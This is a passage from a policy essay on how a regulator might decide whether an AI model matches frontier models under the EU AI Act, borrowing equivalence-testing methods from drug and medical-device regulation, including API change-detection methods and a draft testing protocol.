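| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 145.0 | 120.8 |

Under the fixed reference, a new model scoring 125 in August 2025 would still match the frontier, although the best model 29 months earlier was already slightly better. Under the moving reference, o1 would match in December 2024 but no longer match eight months later, even though it had lost no abilities.

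Later editions of the index cover newer and stronger models, and also revise old scores. One of them puts o1 at 142.7. With a 5-point margin, this revision would not change the result. With a 7.5-point margin, the threshold after GPT-5 would be 142.5 (assuming GPT-5 stayed at 150), so o1 would fall just short in the first edition and just match in the later one. A regulator that used such an index would have to specify the edition as well as the margin.

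If the duties are only meant for unfamiliar models, eight months of public use would justify releasing o1 from them, but GPT-5's arrival didn't make o1 any safer. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will drop out of the class whenever the regulator raises the threshold, but they don't discuss whether any duties should continue for those models.

The Commission's guidelines avoid part of the problem by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. That gives each provider a stable target, but two identical models could end up with different duties. In the example, a model equal to o1 would match the frontier if its provider notified the Commission in December 2024, but not if a second provider notified an identical model in August 2025. For models that the Commission designates under Annex XIII, the rising frontier could also count as a new reason for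 reassessment, though this is an inference because the Act doesn't give examples of such reasons.

### Getting hold of the reference

A generic company needs samples of the original drug to use as the reference in its bioequivalence study. It can usually buy them from a wholesaler, but some brand-name manufacturers refused to sell to potential competitors, which could keep those competitors off the market. This happened especially if a safety programme already restricted who could receive the drug.

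Congress addressed this in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, short for Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples. The Act lets the developer of a generic or biosimilar sue a manufacturer that won't sell it enough of the original on commercially reasonable terms. If the developer wins, the court orders the sale and awards legal costs. The court can also order a payment large enough to deter the manufacturer from refusing again, up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay.

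The AI Act gives a provider no obvious equivalent. A provider that wants to compare its model with the frontier will often have to use a competitor's API, the interface through which customers send prompts to a model and receive answers. The competitor can refuse access. It can also change or withdraw the model, because customers don't hold a copy of it the way a pharmacist holds a bottle of tablets.

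Providers often offer "version-pinned" access, in which a dated name is supposed to refer to one unchanging model. Even then the answers may change, because the provider can alter the hidden instructions, the software or the hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded some of Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who measured the frontier during those weeks could have set the reference too low, much as the weaker batches of Herceptin may have done in the SB3 trial.

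### Checking whether the reference is still the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check a model from its answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token (a token is a word or part of one). Averaging over pairs of answers to the same prompt gives

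distance = similarity within the copy + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity between the two.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the distance. If very few shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

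In simulations with 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. It nearly always detected a completely different model, though its power fell to about 75% for some close relatives. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the versions Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and reports that no company saw the results before publication.)

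Model equality testing is a test of difference, so it has the weaknesses that Schuirmann identified in drug studies. The distance it measures is also only a moderate guide to capability, accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services on programming tasks. A regulator could therefore use the test to detect a change in the reference, but would have to rerun the benchmark to find out whether the reference had become better or worse.

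Later methods are much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They estimate that hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues, and they detected changes as small as a single extra training step. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per service per year at six of the ten companies. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned the probabilities this method needs.

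The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only a model's answers. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer, because a tiny change in the model can then change which is more likely. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and records its consistent mistakes as well as its correct answers. The method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models, although 16 checks can't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 17%. The study also found that 7 of 28 commercial services were inconsistent with the models they were supposed to offer.

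*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest company could make detection harder by recognising test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by mixing answers from the real model and a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with both mixtures and harmless variation in how companies run a model. Its method sets out a range of legitimate configurations before testing and raises an alarm only if the answers fit none of them. This range resembles an equivalence margin because it defines which differences don't matter. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

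### Keeping the reference stable

The easiest remedy is to archive the reference's scores. The regulator measures the reference once and compares later candidates with the stored result, which also fits the word "recorded". It should archive the reference's answer to every question, not just the total. In the earlier example with 2,000 questions, pairing the two models' answers gave a standard error of about 1.0 point. With only the totals, the evaluator would have to use about 1.5 points. The 90% interval would then be −5.4 to −0.6 instead of −4.6 to −1.4, so the candidate would no longer be a proven match with a 5-point margin.

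The reference model's archived answers to a benchmark become useless once the benchmark itself is no longer useful. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models come within 1 percentage point of the maximum score. The regulator then has to test the reference model on new questions, which it can't do if that model is no longer available.

A regulator could avoid this by holding a copy of the reference model itself. Medicine has a precedent in the World Health Organization's international standards, which are physical samples that laboratories use to calibrate their measurements of biological products. When the stock runs low, scientists calibrate a replacement against it. For AI, the risk of theft again favours leaving the model with its owner, who would keep a dated snapshot that the regulator could test privately and check regularly for changes. The Commission's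 power to request access under Article 92 concerns the provider's own compliance, so it isn't clear that the Commission could use it to judge another provider's model.

An open-weight model, which anyone can keep, could serve as a bridge. Suppose the reference scores 4 points above an open-weight model in January and then becomes unavailable. In September the candidate scores 1 point above the same open-weight model, so the estimated difference between candidate and reference is 1 − 4 = −3 points. If each comparison used its own 2,000 questions and had a standard error of 1.0 point, the combined standard error would be about 1.4, and the 90% interval would run from −5.3 to −0.7. That interval is slightly too wide to show a match with a 5-point margin, though a direct comparison with the same −3 estimate and a standard error of 1.0 would have shown one. The bridge also requires its own constancy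 assumption, that the gap measured in January would be the same on September's questions.

None of these remedies settles when to replace the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a review every six months, which would update both the thresholds and the benchmarks. At Epoch's recent rate of about 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by about 7 points between updates. The chairs of the Code suggested reviewing their chapter every two years or so. That may be often enough for procedures but too slow for a reference model, since the frontier would rise by about 28 points in that time.

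Advance notice would let providers plan, but it would also give some of them a reason to wait. A provider whose model matches the current reference but would fall short of the next one could delay its final training run by a few weeks. The regulator could discourage this by announcing the date of each update but not the new threshold. It would also need a rule for sudden jumps. If a much stronger model appeared a week after an update, a fixed schedule would keep the old reference in place for almost six months, and a model well behind the new leader could still count as a match during that time.

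## One model put through the rival tests

A regulator that has set a reference and a margin still has to choose a method, and different methods can lead to different verdicts on the same model. In the example below, a candidate model and a reference model from the leading group take the same tests in four domains. The models and their scores are fictional, and the verdicts only illustrate what might happen if a regulator applied the drug and device methods to AI models.

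| Domain | Candidate minus reference, in percentage points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 |
| Mathematics | −2.0 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
| Software tasks | −6.0 | −9.5 to −2.5 |
| Cyber tasks | +1.0 | −3.0 to +5.0 |
| Average of the four | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.5 |

The interval for the average assumes that the chance errors in the four domains are independent. If they always went in the same direction, the interval would run from −4.9 to +0.9, still within the same 5-point margin.

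The software and cyber intervals are the widest because tests of practical work usually contain fewer tasks. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the tasks in every domain, these interval widths correspond to about 2,100 knowledge questions, 940 mathematics problems, 430 software tasks and 340 cyber tasks.

### The verdicts side by side

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score threshold | Below the frontier | The average is 2 points under the reference's |
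| Margin on the average | Match | The whole interval is above −5 |
| Margin in every domain | Match not shown | The software interval reaches −9.5 |
| Provider must prove a shortfall on the average | Not proved | The whole interval is above −5 |
| Provider must prove a shortfall in a domain | Not proved | No domain's interval lies wholly below −5 |
| 510(k)-style judgement | Depends on the reviewers | They must accept a predicate and decide whether the differences raise new questions |
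| Biosimilar-style review | None yet | Reviewers order more software testing |

The provider would have the extra duties if the regulator used a margin on the average, or if the provider had to prove a shortfall. It would avoid them under the bare threshold, and under the every-domain rule if the regulator had to prove the match.

The bare threshold, used in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, depends only on which model scores higher. When two models are very similar, that can be due to chance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two methods of compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, both of which use a random sample of text to decide how to compress. Changing only that sample reversed which method came out ahead in 5 of 8 comparisons. The fictional candidate is probably weaker than the reference, since the interval for the average excludes zero, but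 the threshold treats a 2-point gap the same as a 20-point one.

An official who looked only for a statistically significant difference would also exempt the provider. *NOLLI* (2026) found a similar result when it tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 models that scored well enough to compare performed equivalently in the two languages, within a margin of 10 points. For four of them, an ordinary test also found a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent", which also describes the candidate's average.

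### What the average hides

The candidate matches on the average because its small differences in other areas offset the effect of the 6-point gap in software. If the regulator gave software half the weight and split the rest equally among the other areas, the average difference would be −3.3 points, with an interval from −5.3 to −1.4, and the regulator could no longer prove a match.

A poor software test would hardly affect the equal-weight average either. With only 50 software tasks, the number Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, the software interval in the example would run from about −16 to +4, too wide to reveal almost anything about the candidate's ability. Yet the interval for the average would be −4.9 to +0.9, so the candidate would still count as a match.

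Drug regulators have the same difficulty when a trial combines several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, into one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that the combined result can look favourable even when the drug worsens the most important outcome. The agency therefore wants companies to examine and report each component, whatever the combined result.

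For the purposes of the AI Act, a strength hidden by the average is more worrying than a hidden weakness. Suppose another candidate is 11 points behind in knowledge, mathematics and software but 10 points ahead on cyber tasks. Its average difference is −5.75, so it would not match, despite its large lead on cyber tasks. A test based on the average would miss that model, and the Commission would have to consider designating it separately under Annex XIII.

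### Leaving it to reviewers

FDA device reviewers would first ask which predicate the provider had chosen, rather than start with an average. Suppose an older member of the leading group scores 5 points lower than the reference on the software tasks. Against that model, the candidate's software difference would be −1.0, with an interval from −4.5 to +2.5 if the comparison were equally precise, and software would no longer be a concern. Device makers propose their own predicates, but a provider that wanted to avoid a match would never propose this one, so an AI regulator would have to choose the predicate itself.

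Reviewers would then ask whether the differences raise new questions. Suppose the candidate's extra point on cyber tasks comes from an ability to attack a type of industrial equipment that the reference can't attack. For a medical device, a new question like this ends the comparison and puts the device in the strictest class. Under the AI Act, though, "not equivalent" would mean lighter duties. A regulator that copied the FDA's flowchart unchanged would release the candidate from the extra duties because the candidate had a new and dangerous ability. To prevent this, the regulator would need a rule sending such models to a full assessment.

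A provider might also propose one predicate for cyber tasks and another for software. The FDA allows something like this for a monitor that measures several vital signs, if each measurement has a predicate and the functions don't interfere with one another. The second condition would be hard for AI models to meet, because a candidate that finds security flaws as well as model A and writes software as well as model B might carry out attacks that neither A nor B could.

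Under a biosimilar-style review, the reviewers would probably accept the knowledge and mathematics results and would concentrate on software. Before requiring more tasks, they would check the test for faults. Singh found that changing the program that extracts the final answer from a model's responses raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the responses were the same. This result covers only one model on one benchmark, but the effect was larger than that of any compression method in the study.

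If a scoring fault accounted for 3 points of the candidate's 6-point shortfall, the corrected software interval would be −6.5 to +0.5, which is still inconclusive. With four times as many tasks and the same estimate, the interval would narrow to −4.8 to −1.3, which would count as a match. The reviewers would need to apply the same correction to the reference. They would also have to decide in advance how much software matters, so that they couldn't dismiss an unwelcome result as unimportant.

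### How far more software tasks would help

Suppose instead that the reviewers find no fault and test the candidate on four times as many software tasks, about 1,700. If the estimate stayed at −6.0, the interval would be −7.8 to −4.3, which still includes −5. To prove a shortfall with the same estimate, the provider would need an interval extending less than 1 point to each side, and therefore more than twelve times as many tasks:

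(3.5 / 1)² ≈ 12.3.

Even then, if the true gap is 6 points, the provider would have only about a 50% chance of success, because a new estimate is as likely to fall below 6 points as above it. For an 80% chance, it would need about 28 times as many tasks, or roughly 12,000.

Singh gives a formula that a regulator could use to plan this. Write p for the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two models is right, δ for the margin and g for the true gap, all as fractions. The number of tasks for an 80% chance of proving a match is about

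n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / (δ − g))².

With p at 20% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives the earlier figures of about 500 tasks for equal models and 3,100 for a gap of 3 points. For a gap of 4 points it gives 12,000, and as the gap approaches 5, the number grows without limit. (Singh presents the formula as giving 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test. For equal models it gives only about 60%, because the estimate has a 20% chance of being too high and a 20% chance of being too low. For the one-sided question in "match or exceed", 80% is right.)

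The formula depends on how often the models disagree, which a small pilot study can estimate, and not on how difficult the tasks are. By Singh's figures, proving that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original takes about 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 749 on the harder GPQA, because compression changes fewer answers on GPQA.

A regulator should do this calculation before ordering a test, and will sometimes conclude that the test isn't worth running. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used an equivalence test with a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, but not on an official 77-question exam, which was too short to show equivalence within 2 points.

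Researchers can also report a near miss. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.3-chat matched GPT-5.2 within the researchers' preset margin of 5 points. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so they claimed near-parity rather than a match. A regulator has no middle option, because the extra duties either apply or don't.

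Repeated testing also raises the error rate. If the regulator tests at the 5% level, gets an inconclusive result, adds tasks and tests again, the chance of wrongly declaring a match can approach 10%. Testing at 2.5% each time keeps that chance within 5% but widens the intervals.

### The cost of requiring every domain

Requiring a match in every domain seems safer than relying on an average, but a candidate that really is equal to the reference will often fail. If each of four independent tests has 90% power, all four succeed only about 66% of the time:

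0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The tests in the example are weaker than that. With the numbers of tasks estimated above, a model equal to the reference would almost always pass in knowledge and would pass in mathematics 96% of the time, but in software only 76% and in cyber tasks 66%. It would pass all four about 48% of the time, so a regulator with the burden of proof would lose about half its cases against models exactly as good as the reference.

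Some drug companies have the same problem. A migraine drug, for instance, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA advises companies to think carefully before using more than two such requirements. It also refuses to allow a higher error rate for each one to compensate, because every requirement has a medical reason. The remaining option is to run larger studies. For an 80% chance of passing all four tests, a model that equals the frontier needs about a 95% chance of passing each, which takes around 850 tasks per domain. The example has half that number in software and fewer in cyber.

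If the provider has the burden, the every-domain rule has the opposite fault. The provider could avoid the extra duties by proving a shortfall in any one of the four domains, so it gets four chances. For a candidate exactly 5 points behind in every domain, the chance of wrongly proving at least one shortfall is about 19%, rather than the 5% for a single test. The regulator could correct this by requiring proof at the stricter 1.25% level in each domain.

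Requiring a match in every domain makes sense for a medicine, because a copy with one serious fault is a bad copy. For an AI model, the same rule would let a provider avoid the extra duties by making its model bad at one thing, even if the model were the best in the world at cyber attacks. A stricter error rate would not remove that incentive. The average across domains is a better test of whether a model belongs to the leading group, provided the regulator also checks each domain for dangerous strengths.

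### A draft protocol

A regulator would have to settle the following points before anyone ran a test. The entries are suggestions for the fictional candidate, and no regulator has adopted them.

1. **Reference.** The regulator names a dated version of the weakest model in the leading group. It also tests an older model known to be weaker, to check that the tasks can tell models apart.

2. **Tasks.** The regulator publishes the domains, the number of tasks and the running conditions, including tools, attempts and scoring software. It keeps some of the tasks secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if the regulator gets a substantially better score than the provider did with the same stated methods, the regulator's score should count.

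3. **Margin and its reason.** The margin is 5 points on the average, and the regulator explains why a larger gap would matter. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, the researchers justified a margin of 3 points out of 100 as about a fifth of the usual spread of scores. They also reported results for 5 and 7 points. The candidate would fail to match with a margin of 3, and readers should be able to see that.

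4. **Rule for combining domains.** The four domains count equally. A weakness in one does not exempt the model, and a marked strength in a dangerous one leads to a separate review.

5. **Burden.** Above the compute threshold, the provider must prove a shortfall. Below it, the Commission must prove a match.

6. **Inconclusive results.** The regulator may order one further round of testing, of a size fixed beforehand, and tests at the 2.5% level in each round. If the result is still inconclusive, whoever has the burden loses. The decision says that the evidence was insufficient, not that the models are the same or different.

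7. **Retained evidence.** The provider keeps the tested version, and the regulator keeps both models' answers, matched task by task. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), researchers kept the results of 5,000 tasks under each of two conditions but didn't link them. They had to base their equivalence test on three overall averages per condition. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with the individual answers needed to check it.

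8. **Review date.** The regulator reviews the reference, tasks and margin every six months, and sooner if a new model beats the reference by more than 10 points. A test already under way continues under the old rules.
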